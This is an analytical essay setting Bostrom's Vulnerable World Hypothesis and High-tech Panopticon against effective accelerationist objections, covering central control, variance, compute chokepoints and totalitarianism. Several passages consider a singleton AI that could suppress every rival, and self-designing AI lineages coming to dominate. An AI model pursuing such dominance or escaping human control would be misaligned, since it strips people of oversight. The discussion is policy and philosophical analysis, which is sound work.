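# The effective accelerationist case against central control of AI and Bostrom's surveillance scenario

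## What Bostrom wrote and who the accelerationists are

Effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022. Its followers want people to develop technology, and above all artificial intelligence, as fast as possible and without restraint from any central authority. They believe markets and open competition steer technology better than a government or committee could, and they distrust the power that central control would require.

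The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an opposing argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in *Global Policy* in November 2019, about two and a half years before the effective accelerationist movement had a name. Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that some future invention might wreck any civilization that discovers it. If so, general protection would require two things that no society has ever had: policing that stops nearly everyone who would cause such destruction before they act, and a global authority that can restrain states.

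### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is an idea, a discovery or an invention. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of gray. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than care or wisdom. People cannot un-invent things, so if the urn holds a black ball and they keep drawing, somebody will eventually pull it out.

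Bostrom knows the urn metaphor is crude. In its simple version, the colour of every ball is a complete surprise, so trying to steer research would be pointless. He later supposes that the balls differ in texture, which gives some clue to their colour. He also supposes that elastic bands join some of them, so that one invention pulls out others, and he replaces the single hand with a crowd of prospectors all reaching in at once.

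Bostrom illustrates a black ball with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had called the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions "moonshine". Irritated, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom asks what Szilard could have done if a bomb had needed only an electric current sent through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

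In Bostrom's telling, Szilard can do little. If he hides his reasons, he cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, and if he explains them, he spreads the secret. He can go to Einstein and then to Roosevelt, as he did in reality, and perhaps win a ban on nuclear physics. But the students and professors forced out of their departments will wonder why, some of them will work it out, and scientists abroad will discover the same thing independently. The government could try to control the materials instead. Civilization needs metal, so the government would have to confiscate glass, batteries and magnets, and bits of glass would still be around for years. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists and people who were merely curious would be destroying cities. Bostrom expects police raids, paid informers and on-the-spot executions, and he calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic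 one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

This counterfactual doesn't prove anything about what the urn contains, but it weakens the inference that we must have managed the nuclear age well because we survived it. Bostrom grants that treaties helped keep the number of nuclear states down to nine. But those treaties also benefited from the fact that, by luck, the material for a nuclear weapon is hard to produce.

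### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) is, roughly, that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition".

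That condition is today's world order, and Bostrom gives it three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act. Second, the capacity for global governance is limited, and no mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

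Bostrom counts an event as "devastation" if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts longer than a decade. He notes that 15 per cent is more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined, and that the Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less. He sets the threshold below human extinction because he wants to know when the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures, and harm well short of extinction might do that.

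The hypothesis has no date attached, so the fact that humanity has drawn no black ball so far is only weak evidence against it. Anyone who wants to reject it therefore has to argue about what future technology could do or how societies would respond. The hypothesis also leaves room for survival, since it applies only if the world stays roughly as it is.

Bostrom sorts the ways in which a world could be vulnerable into four types:

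- **Type-1 ("easy nukes").** Some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would very probably devastate civilization with it.
- **Type-2a ("safe first strike").** Powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so, as two nuclear rivals would if whichever struck first came through nearly unharmed.
- **Type-2b ("worse global warming").** A great many actors each gain from some slightly damaging act, and the damage adds up to devastation.
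- **Type-0 ("surprising strangelets").** A technology carries a hidden risk, so that well-meaning and well-coordinated people use it in good faith and destroy civilization by accident, as in a physics experiment that turned the planet into an exotic form of matter.

Type-1 is the vulnerability that leads to mass surveillance, and it covers more than homemade bombs. The harder a weapon is to make, the more destructive it must be to qualify. Bostrom thinks that if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive and the case might not qualify. If the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, the case would qualify, because only one group would have to succeed.

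### Four ways to make the world safe

The hypothesis makes disaster depend on continued technological development, human motives, and weak policing and governance, so societies could in principle reduce the risk in four ways. They could restrict technological development, change people's motives so that hardly anyone wants to cause destruction, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. Bostrom thinks the first two hold only limited promise.

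A general halt to technology would require something close to an end of inventive activity everywhere. Bostrom calls this hardly realistic, and says the permanent stagnation it would bring would be so harmful that it would itself count as an existential catastrophe. An accelerationist could agree with that. Bostrom recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones to try to make the protection arrive first. For instance, he would discourage work on laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium, and boost systems that monitor disease outbreaks. This approach gives people more time to prepare, but it does not help where defence stays permanently much harder than attack.

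Changing motives works less well against Type-1 threats. If one willing person is enough, the apocalyptic residual has to shrink to zero. Even if more are needed, Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the Type-1 risk. Nobody knows whether a future black ball would require one attacker, a hundred or many thousands before civilization fell, so he suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers reduces it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude (the logarithm of 2 to base 10). If the scenarios that would now prove fatal are spread evenly over three orders of magnitude, halving the residual averts about a tenth of them; over six orders, it averts about a twentieth. The result depends on that even spread, which reflects ignorance more than evidence, but some such assumption is hard to avoid when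 nobody knows what the weapon is.

Motives matter more when few actors hold the power. Making two or three governments somewhat more peaceable could defuse a Type-2a danger, and screening staff at certain laboratories could help in the first years of a hazardous biotechnology. Bostrom is again pessimistic about Type-2b dangers. He guesses that a private gain of less than 1 per cent of annual income might tempt half the world's population into an act that is ruinous in aggregate.

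He also considers narrower countermeasures, such as censoring dangerous findings, restricting materials or deterring attackers with the certainty of capture. Each helps in some cases, but none is a general solution, because other scientists rediscover suppressed findings, materials such as glass and batteries are already everywhere, and some attackers do not mind being caught. That leaves policing, which deals with individuals and small groups, and governance, which deals with states. Even a perfect domestic police force would not restrain a state, so some dangers need both. If a pathogen could kill billions, a single state that declined to watch its citizens, perhaps out of respect for their privacy, would expose everyone else. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that harbours pirates and terrorists.

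He concludes that with both in place, the world could safely continue its scientific and technological development even if the VWH is true. In the paper's argument, the purpose of surveillance and intense control of people is to avoid having to stop inventing.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates policing of that quality with a vignette, the "High-tech Panopticon", named after the prison design in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a device with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI programs classify what the wearer is doing in real time, based on hand movements and nearby objects. When something looks suspicious, the system relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex staffed day and night, where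 a "freedom officer" reviews the video and audio.

The officer can then speak to the wearer over an audio link to ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a rapid-response police unit or a drone. A wearer who ignores repeated warnings may be arrested. Nobody may take the tag off except in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. Software protects privacy by blurring intimate body parts, and it can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Both AI and human overseers watch the officers. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the Orwellian name is deliberate, as a reminder of the full range of ways people could use such a system.

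Bostrom's cost estimate has drawn attention to the vignette as more than a fable, so it is worth checking. He writes that if the system came to cost around $140 per person per year, continuous monitoring of the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He does not say when the cost might fall that far, or whether he measures GDP at market exchange rates or at purchasing-power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries. The claim requires world GDP above $14,000 per person, and in 2019 it held only at purchasing-power parity. At market rates, GDP was about $11,400 per person, so monitoring 7.7 billion people would have cost some $1.1 trillion, or roughly 1.2 per cent of GDP. At purchasing-power parity, GDP was somewhere above $17,000 per person, and the share would have been about 0.8 per cent.

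By 2026, growth and inflation had raised world GDP per head at market rates to around $15,000. At $140 each, covering 8.3 billion people would cost nearly $1.2 trillion, which is a little over 0.9 per cent of world GDP at market rates and somewhat more than half a per cent at purchasing-power parity. So the claim now holds on either measure, provided the $140 has not risen with prices.

The difference between 0.9 and 1.2 per cent matters little to the argument. The $140 figure is less certain, because it has to cover wages as well as cameras, and the wage bill depends on how often the AI sends an officer a false alarm. Bostrom gives no rate for false alarms. He suggests that at this price the system might pay for itself, since it could nearly eliminate many forms of crime and save money on police, courts and prisons. That is plausible only if the system works as he describes.

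### How much of this Bostrom endorses

Bostrom advocates less than his vignette suggests, but more than his disclaimers do. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be "at all confident" that it is false. He offers no overall judgement on surveillance or world government. He covers their drawbacks almost entirely in one short passage, which concedes, among other things, that they could help despots, and he warns readers that its brevity doesn't mean the objections are weak. He suggests starting with modest steps, such as tracking key biological materials and checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories.

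However, Bostrom calls the protection that surveillance and global governance would bring "a considerable reason" in their favour, whose strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. Philosophers call this a *pro tanto* reason, one that counts but that other reasons may outweigh. He also argues for building the capacity before any particular danger is apparent.

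A commenter on a forum for effective altruists, responding to the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, complains that critics often misread Bostrom. According to the commenter, Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if there is a biological black ball that could kill billions in a single use. The complaint is half right. Bostrom does not say that the world needs the Panopticon now, but his summary for policymakers goes beyond the biological case. He writes there that civilization would need ubiquitous real-time surveillance worldwide to have a general capacity to deal with inventions that democratize mass destruction, and that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to be in place before the technology exists. The paper offers no other way to get general protection if the vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) is true.

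The control he describes is also narrower than the word "totalitarian" implies, at least in theory. The VWH supports policing that can suppress acts a very large majority strongly condemns, and governance that can settle disputes between states where failure would mean devastation. It gives no reason to make states cooperate on other matters. However, it does not require the authority to be legitimate. Bostrom says that, as far as the hypothesis goes, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would suffice.

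Such a superpower comes close to what Bostrom had earlier called a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful and friendly machine might too. Bostrom also counts a world in which all advanced cultures have come to share the same basic values. A singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

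Every singleton can solve global coordination problems, and in the 2019 article Bostrom argues that the present world order lacks this ability. What he proposes there still differs from a singleton. He writes of a "unipolar world order" and of "global governance", and the governance he asks for could in principle deal only with arms races and black-ball technologies and leave taxes and borders alone. But a body strong enough to disarm the great powers might not stay within those limits. In the earlier note, he thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind.

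### The accelerationists

Effective accelerationism, the movement that opposes this kind of control, began partly as a joke. A pseudonymous Twitter account called Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, announced it in May 2022. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the account's owner later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into the dangers of AI. The account belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google's parent company, Alphabet. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2023, he says that he wrote the movement's manifesto with a second pseudonymous account, bayeslord, and that he wanted to counter a spreading pessimism about technology.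 By then he had quit his job, moved back in with his parents and spent about $100,000 on computer chips. He now runs Extropic, a company that designs physics-based hardware for AI.

Their main early text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), is a list of points jotted down after conversations. It starts from thermodynamics, describing life as matter that has adapted to capture energy and spread, and markets as a later form of the same process, a kind of intelligence that moves resources to where they are useful. *Notes* then argues that a civilization adapts only if it keeps its "variance", meaning the differences among its people, firms and ideas, and that control from the top tends to reduce variance. The accelerationists want to help this process along rather than slow it down. Their view can still leave room for some safety work. Bayeslord, as quoted by The New Atlantis, called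 work on the reliability of AI systems valuable, while hoping that "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry" would lose.

The movement gained money and fame in 2023. On 16 October the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) declared his belief in accelerationism in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which closes with a list of "patron saints" that begins with the Beff Jezos and bayeslord accounts. According to Verdon and his host on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Forbes* identified him as Beff Jezos in December, mainly by comparing recordings of his voice. Verdon confirmed it but objected that anonymity had let him criticize powerful AI companies, which would now know where to apply pressure. Bayeslord was still anonymous at the time of the podcast. Verdon and Andreessen have both stayed in the debate. In *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), released in April 2026 by Andreessen's firm a16z,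 Verdon debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, on whether anyone can or should steer the progress of AI. Andreessen now advises the US President as a member of a council on science and technology, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*.

Neither of the two founding texts names Bostrom or the vulnerable world hypothesis. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* does mention a "CCP-style panopticon", referring to the Chinese Communist Party, but cites it as an example of a state that can see everything and, it argues, still cannot steer a society. Andreessen puts "existential risk" first among the slogans of what he considers a campaign against technology, and counts central planning among his enemies. The nearest thing to a direct link is *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's earlier book on the dangers of advanced AI. It is on the reading lists for Aarthi and Sriram's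 *Marc Andreessen on AI saving us all* and for an episode of The Ben & Marc Show, which Andreessen hosts with his business partner Ben Horowitz. The urn and the freedom tag do not come from that book. The accelerationists wrote against regulators, planners and people who worry about AI, so anyone who wants to use their objections against the 2019 article has to apply them to a scheme meant to stop a handful of murderers, not to run the economy.

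## The objection that central control cannot work

The accelerationists' first objection is that nobody could steer a society from the top, even with good intentions and complete surveillance. Verdon and bayeslord made this case in 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, in the form of loose bullet points. Put in order, their argument has six premises:

1. A civilization is a complex adaptive system. People form firms, states and other "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and the whole behaves chaotically.
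2. Whoever sits at the top sees only part of it. People gather information imperfectly, and more of it gets lost on the way up the hierarchy.
3. Controllers use models that are too simple. Most are "first-order", which means they assume that twice the intervention has twice the effect, or "second-order", which adds one correction to that.
4. Complete information would not solve the problem. Even with a "CCP-style panopticon", controllers would still rely on models that humans can interpret and put into words, and no such model can capture a chaotic system.
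5. A hierarchy fails if its top fails. Anyone who corrupts the "root nodes" corrupts everything below them.
6. Controllers suppress variance to make society easier to steer. This costs adaptability, so in the long run an adaptive society will outperform a static one.

Verdon and bayeslord conclude that people should let the system adapt by itself. They argue that when a new technology appears, people should find out through the market what it is good for.

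Andreessen reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument. He relies on the "knowledge problem" of the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in the 1940s that no planner can collect the facts an economy runs on, because they are spread among millions of people. Prices let strangers use those facts without anyone collecting them. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. In Andreessen's version, all real information is "on the edges", with the people closest to the buyer, and the people at the centre know nothing. He is arguing against central economic planning, and the record of planned economies supports him.

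### Planning an economy and stopping a murderer

Bostrom's scheme requires much less than a planned economy does. A controller who only has to stop a few acts that almost everyone condemns doesn't need a working model of society. Narrow global prohibitions have also worked. In a footnote, Bostrom mentions the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Its negotiators named the substances and left firms to find substitutes.

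Hayek's problem also changes, because prices carry information that buyers and sellers reveal by trading, whereas somebody building a weapon in a garage hides what they know. The crucial knowledge is still at the edges, as Andreessen says, but the market can't reliably gather it either. The wearable cameras in Bostrom's scenario are meant to gather it there by watching people directly.

However, a scheme with a narrow aim can still fail. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the part of the apocalyptic residual that no threat of punishment would deter. In a world of 8.3 billion people, that is more than 8,300. If 8,300 people each made one attempt, police who stopped 99 per cent would let 83 through. For an even chance of stopping them all, the police could have no more than about a one in 12,000 chance of missing each attempt. These figures exaggerate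 the task, because not everyone in the residual would try and some who tried would fail. But against a pathogen that has to be released only once, the police would have to stop every attempt, and Bostrom himself notes that even well-run states don't prevent every murder.

False alarms, however, support the objection. If the software wrongly flagged one wearer in 10,000 each day, a city of a million people would produce a hundred false alarms a day, which its police could probably handle. But to catch nearly every plotter, the operators would have to make the software more sensitive, and the false alarms would multiply. How much they multiplied would depend on whether dangerous acts look different from acts that nobody wants to forbid, a question Bostrom raises but leaves open. Mixing a bomb from rare ingredients might look different, but growing a pathogen may look the same on camera as growing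 a vaccine strain. Hayek's point does apply to Bostrom's scenario in that case, because the person who knows the difference is the one at the bench.

The premise about models that humans can interpret is weaker. It counts more against human planners than against machines, because software could sort innocent from suspicious behaviour using patterns that nobody can put into words.

Verdon supports the argument about corruption at the top with an analogy from his own field, quantum error correction. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he described how engineers spread information over many fragile quantum bits, so that a fault in one place doesn't destroy it. He wants power over AI to be spread out in the same way, and he pointed to the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when a few board members nearly brought down the company. The analogy is good, but it favours decentralization only as long as no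 small group can do unlimited damage. Spreading power out protects against local faults, and a Type-1 technology would let a local fault spread everywhere. If any of several thousand people could destroy civilization, each of them would be a single point of failure, and spreading power more widely would add to their number. Bostrom concedes that a world government would be a single point of failure too.

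### Fisher's theorem

Verdon and bayeslord also claim that suppressing variance reduces adaptability, so a controller might stop every murderer and still leave society worse at coping with change. They derive this claim from the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In their paraphrase, average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness.

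Stated properly, the theorem is that natural selection increases mean fitness at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness. Fitness here means a type's rate of growth. Additive genetic variance is the part of the variation in fitness that comes from adding up the average effects of individual genes. For types that simply copy themselves, as in the example below, it is the variance of their growth rates.

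Suppose a population is split equally between two types, one growing at 10 per cent per period and the other at 5. Mean growth is 7.5 per cent, and each type lies 0.025 from the mean, so the variance is 0.025² = 0.000625. In *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Baez (2021) proves the theorem from the "replicator equation", in which a type's share *p* changes at the rate *p* × (its growth rate − the mean). The faster type's share therefore rises at first by 0.5 × 0.025 = 0.0125 per period, and the slower type's falls by the same amount. This raises mean growth by 0.0125 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.000625, which equals the variance, as the theorem requires.

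After 100 periods of continuous growth, the faster type outnumbers the slower by about 148 to 1 (*e*⁵) and makes up 99.3 per cent of the population. Mean growth has risen to almost 10 per cent, but selection in a fixed environment uses up the variance it depends on. The variance has fallen to about 0.000017, less than a thirtieth of its initial value, so mean growth has nearly stopped rising.

If conditions then change so that the two growth rates swap, mean growth drops to just over 5 per cent. The type that now grows faster starts from a share of 0.7 per cent and needs another 100 periods to get back to half. If it had died out before the change, growth would stay at 5 per cent. The sound core of the e/acc view is that a society that expects its circumstances to change has reason to keep alternatives that look inferior today. But Fisher's theorem doesn't supply that reason, because it describes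 how selection acts on the differences present at a given moment and doesn't cover what may be useful later. The example also creates a problem for the accelerationists, since open competition nearly eliminated the type that was needed later.

The theorem is also limited because, as Baez shows, the variance equals only the change in mean fitness that comes from shifts in the types' shares. It leaves out changes in the growth rates themselves. If a type pollutes its surroundings or provokes an arms race as it spreads, everyone's growth rate may fall by more than selection raises the mean. Frank (2009), in *Natural selection maximizes Fisher information*, explains that Fisher counted such effects as changes in the environment and set them aside. Baez concludes that variance in fitness causes change but may not cause progress, even in the sense of higher mean fitness.

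A high growth rate is also not the same as a good society. Verdon and bayeslord argue from variance in fitness to variance in everything, though many differences among people have no effect on growth and some are harmful. The apocalyptic residual is itself a product of human variety. A police force that suppressed only its attacks would remove very little variety that a society might need later, but watching everyone to find those few people could remove much more. Bostrom admits that people who feel they are always on the record may become "blandly conventional".

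### One AI or many

In July 2026 Verdon applied the argument to AI in an exchange on X. "Physics tells us a singleton AI would be far from optimal," he wrote. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that one better replicator might take nearly everything, and Verdon answered that diversity is a hedge.

Each is right under different conditions. Roon's outcome follows when growth rates are fixed and nothing keeps the types apart, as in the example, where an advantage of five percentage points was enough for one type to reach 99 per cent of the population. Verdon's answer becomes relevant when the environment varies, because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. Suppose a desert plant whose seeds all sprout at once multiplies fourfold in a wet year and shrinks to a fifth in a dry one. Its average multiplier is 2.1, but over one year of each kind its population changes by a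 factor of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the line is dying out. A plant that holds some seeds back, a strategy biologists call "bet-hedging", might multiply by 1.5 in a wet year and hold steady in a dry one. Its average is only 1.25, but it grows by half every two years. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* explains that a lineage's growth over generations depends on the geometric mean of its multipliers rather than their ordinary average.

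But the plant that hedges is a single type, and its seeds differ only in when they sprout. One AI system could hedge in the same way by running many different strategies, designs or subordinate agents, and Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows for that variety. Verdon's reply therefore counts against a uniform world but not against a varied singleton. He could plausibly say that a singleton would be tempted to reduce its own variety, but that is a claim about politics or psychology and does not follow from physics. Hedging also doesn't always help. According to *Bet-hedging in innate and adaptive immune systems*, recent theoretical work suggests that hedging loses its benefit and specialists do better when conditions fluctuate too often within an organism's lifetime.

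AI systems that design their successors may not follow the biological pattern. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, replaces small random mutations with a branching tree, in which each program designs its descendants and humans decide how much computing power each one gets. In this model fitness need not rise, and may even fall towards zero, because a successful program can design poor successors. The long-run outcome depends on how well a program's descendants do, which Harris also measures with a geometric mean across generations. If fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of faithful copies, the population's fitness converges on the highest value among reachable programs.

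That result is closer to roon's prediction than to Verdon's, although several different programs could share the top value. Unlike real AI systems, Harris's programs also can't communicate or respond to what others do. Whether one system takes over depends on such details, on how fast conditions change, and on whether the leader can keep its rivals from copying it, and physics doesn't determine any of these.

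### An error that ends the trial

Hedging also explains why Bostrom's worry is hard to answer with more experimentation. If the desert plant's multiplier in a bad year is zero instead of a fifth, its geometric mean is zero, however good the other years are. Learning by trial and error has the same weakness, because it works only if someone survives the errors.

Bostrom's nuclear examples show the difference. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists calculated that their bomb would yield about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would not contribute. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and the scientists learned from the mistake. During the Manhattan Project, physicists had calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded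 that it could not. If they had been as wrong about that as the Castle Bravo scientists were about lithium, nobody would have been left to correct the theory.

Evolution has proceeded through fatal errors for billions of years, as an accelerationist can point out, but the lineages that made them are gone. Bostrom notes that some species may have died out because of adaptations that at first helped them, such as specializing in a narrow habitat. Evolution continued because other species lived elsewhere or in different ways. Diversity protects against such errors only when the alternatives don't all fail together, and a pathogen that can infect anyone would reach competing firms and rival states alike. Verdon and bayeslord want civilization to spread beyond the solar system, which might one day give it branches that fail separately, but it doesn't have them yet.

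Waiting for the danger to appear before building any controls is another form of trial and error, and Bostrom doubts that it would work. In his worst case, a laboratory publishes a result, a blogger works out how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction, and governments have hours or days to respond. A surveillance system would take years to build. But the accelerationists are right that a global system of control could also be a mistake that nobody can correct. Bostrom concedes that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. Since waiting and central control could both be irreversible mistakes, a general argument for experimentation is not enough to choose between them.

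### The will of the universe

The argument about variance rests on a larger claim about where the universe is going. Verdon and bayeslord take this claim from the physicist Jeremy England's theory of "dissipative adaptation". Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* explains that, under this theory, groups of atoms in certain conditions naturally rearrange themselves to burn more and more energy. *Notes* extends this into a general law that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy, or disorder. They write that effective accelerationism "aims to follow the 'will of the universe'".

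The physics does not support so broad a claim. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay by a critic who accepts England's derivation, points out that it applies to systems that receive energy from an outside source, as the Earth does from the Sun. As far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole has no such source. Even for the Earth, more dissipation makes an outcome more likely only if the other terms in England's equation are equal, and those terms depend on chemical details that nobody can calculate for a whole planet. Mercury absorbs roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth and has no life. Life would also be a poor way to maximize entropy, since throwing a bacterial colony's nutrients into a black hole would produce far more entropy than feeding them to the bacteria. England was cautious too. In a 2015 passage that a reader quoted in reply to the essay, he wrote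 that dissipative adaptation "should seem like too simple an idea to be true".

Even if the physics were right, it would not follow that people should help the process along. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that facts about what is do not by themselves entail anything about what ought to be. The critic's example is infant death, which was natural for most of history and which people rightly fought. He adds that a tendency people can choose to resist is not much like a physical law, since a person who falls out of an aeroplane cannot choose to resist gravity.

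Some who share the accelerationists' outlook agree with this. An essay republished by the Foundation for American Innovation, whose author professes a "philosophical affinity" for the movement, declines to draw conclusions about what we ought to do from the physics. The author argues that energy can do useful work, but what counts as useful depends on who is judging. If an AI rearranged the solar system into an intricate crystal, there would be no thermodynamic reason to object.

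Verdon's best answer avoids the gap between is and ought. On the podcast he argued that things will converge on whatever arrangement of matter grows fastest, so people can either align themselves with growth or get left behind. This is advice about survival, and its only premise about values is that people want something of theirs to last. But it also needs a reliable forecast, and he had argued in the same conversation that chaos makes detailed forecasts impossible because small measurement errors grow exponentially. He exempts predictions based on the laws of physics, much as one can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. That would be a fair reply if growth could be predicted from those laws, but England's theory doesn't establish that it can.

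Following the advice would also preserve nothing that people care about if the fastest-growing arrangement contains none of it, and *Notes* professes no particular allegiance to biological life. When Fridman raised the worry that natural selection might favour AI over humans, Verdon answered that people would shape AI through the market, as they once bred wolves into dogs. But breeders decide what they want and choose which animals reproduce, which is quite different from following the will of the universe. A singleton that could suppress every rival on Earth also couldn't be left behind, because no one would be ahead of it, so Verdon would have to show that it would fail for some other reason.

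## The objection that control would become tyranny

The accelerationists' second objection is that a world authority would be terrible to live under, even if no rival could outcompete it. They make two independent claims. Andreessen argues that AI is so easy to build and copy that only a totalitarian state could contain it. He and Verdon also argue that safety rules end up serving people who want power or market share, whatever danger the rules address.

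### Mathematics, code and chips

Andreessen argued in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), published four months before his manifesto, that containing AI would require tyranny. He grants that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things. But he writes that AI, unlike plutonium, is easy to come by because it is only "math and code", which anyone can learn from free courses and copy from open-source projects. To stop its spread, he argues, a world government would have to monitor every computer and send agents to seize stray GPUs, the chips that run AI. After that, he says, "we would not have a society left to protect".

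Verdon made much the same case to the physicist Steve Hsu in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a podcast episode from July 2026. He said there would always be a rebellious group somewhere, so the enforcers would have to control "every ounce of compute" and ban whole branches of knowledge.

Bostrom would agree with much of this reasoning. In his story about the easy bomb, the ingredients are everywhere, so the state has to watch everyone. Andreessen takes this conclusion as proof that nobody should attempt such control, while Bostrom thinks people might accept the surveillance if the alternative were the death of billions. They disagree about whether AI, or something people could make with it, is that dangerous, and pointing out that AI consists of mathematics and code doesn't settle the question. Andreessen's fallback, apart from using AI for defence, is to prevent crimes where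 possible and prosecute the rest, but prosecution comes too late for a pathogen that needs only one release.

He is also wrong about the most powerful systems, which take a great many chips to train. California's AI safety law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might get 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, one chip would need roughly 7,900 years to train such a model, and a company would need about 32,000 chips to finish in three months. A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the leading chips. A government could therefore find out who was training such models by monitoring a few factories and very large data centres, without monitoring people's laptops.

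Those chokepoints will not last forever. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. After eight years, one H100 could do the same job in about 14 months. Running a finished model also takes far less computing power than training it, and nobody can recall a model once its makers have published its weights, the numbers that training produces. Control over chips can therefore give people time to build other protections. If the dangerous ability eventually requires only equipment that fits in a basement, people will face Andreessen's choice between tyranny and letting it spread.

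Bostrom suggests similar but narrower controls for biology. Instead of letting anybody buy a DNA synthesis machine, governments could leave synthesis to a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order. Suppliers could check who their customers are, and hobbyists could need a licence. These rules would inconvenience amateur biologists, but they would not require anyone to wear a camera. Bostrom warns that they would cover only some dangers and might work only for a while. The charge of totalitarianism therefore has force against his general solution, but very little against the partial measures he recommends trying first.

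### Turnkey totalitarianism

Critics of the general solution can cite Bostrom's own paper. He writes that a state that put its citizens' privacy first, and so exposed everyone else to a pathogen, would be "a delinquent member of the international community", even if it governed itself admirably in every other way. He says only that other states would have grounds for complaint, but the global authority he describes would exist to make such a state comply.

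Bostrom's remark that one dominant superpower could in theory suffice sounds just as alarming. Andreessen is badly placed to object, because his 2023 essay calls for government and industry to drive American and Western AI to "absolute global dominance", including inside China. He means dominance in technology, but a country that achieved it would be the obvious candidate for Bostrom's superpower. Verdon is more consistent. He told Hsu that the greatest danger is a large gap in AI power, because a company or country far ahead of the others could predict and control them.

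In his paper, Bostrom writes that a state without universal monitoring might lock people up in advance if it judged from "unreliable indicators" that they had more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He doesn't recommend this, but he predicts that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

The true ratio could be much worse. If one person in a million is a plotter, someone who shows a warning sign has a 1 per cent chance of being a plotter only if the sign is about 10,000 times as common among plotters as among everyone else. Suppose every plotter shows the sign, but so does one innocent person in a hundred. Police who jailed everyone with the sign would jail 10,000 innocent people for each plotter, or 83 million worldwide, about seven times as many people as the world's prisons now hold. A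 frightened majority with a poor test would be enough to cause this, even if no tyrant seized the system.

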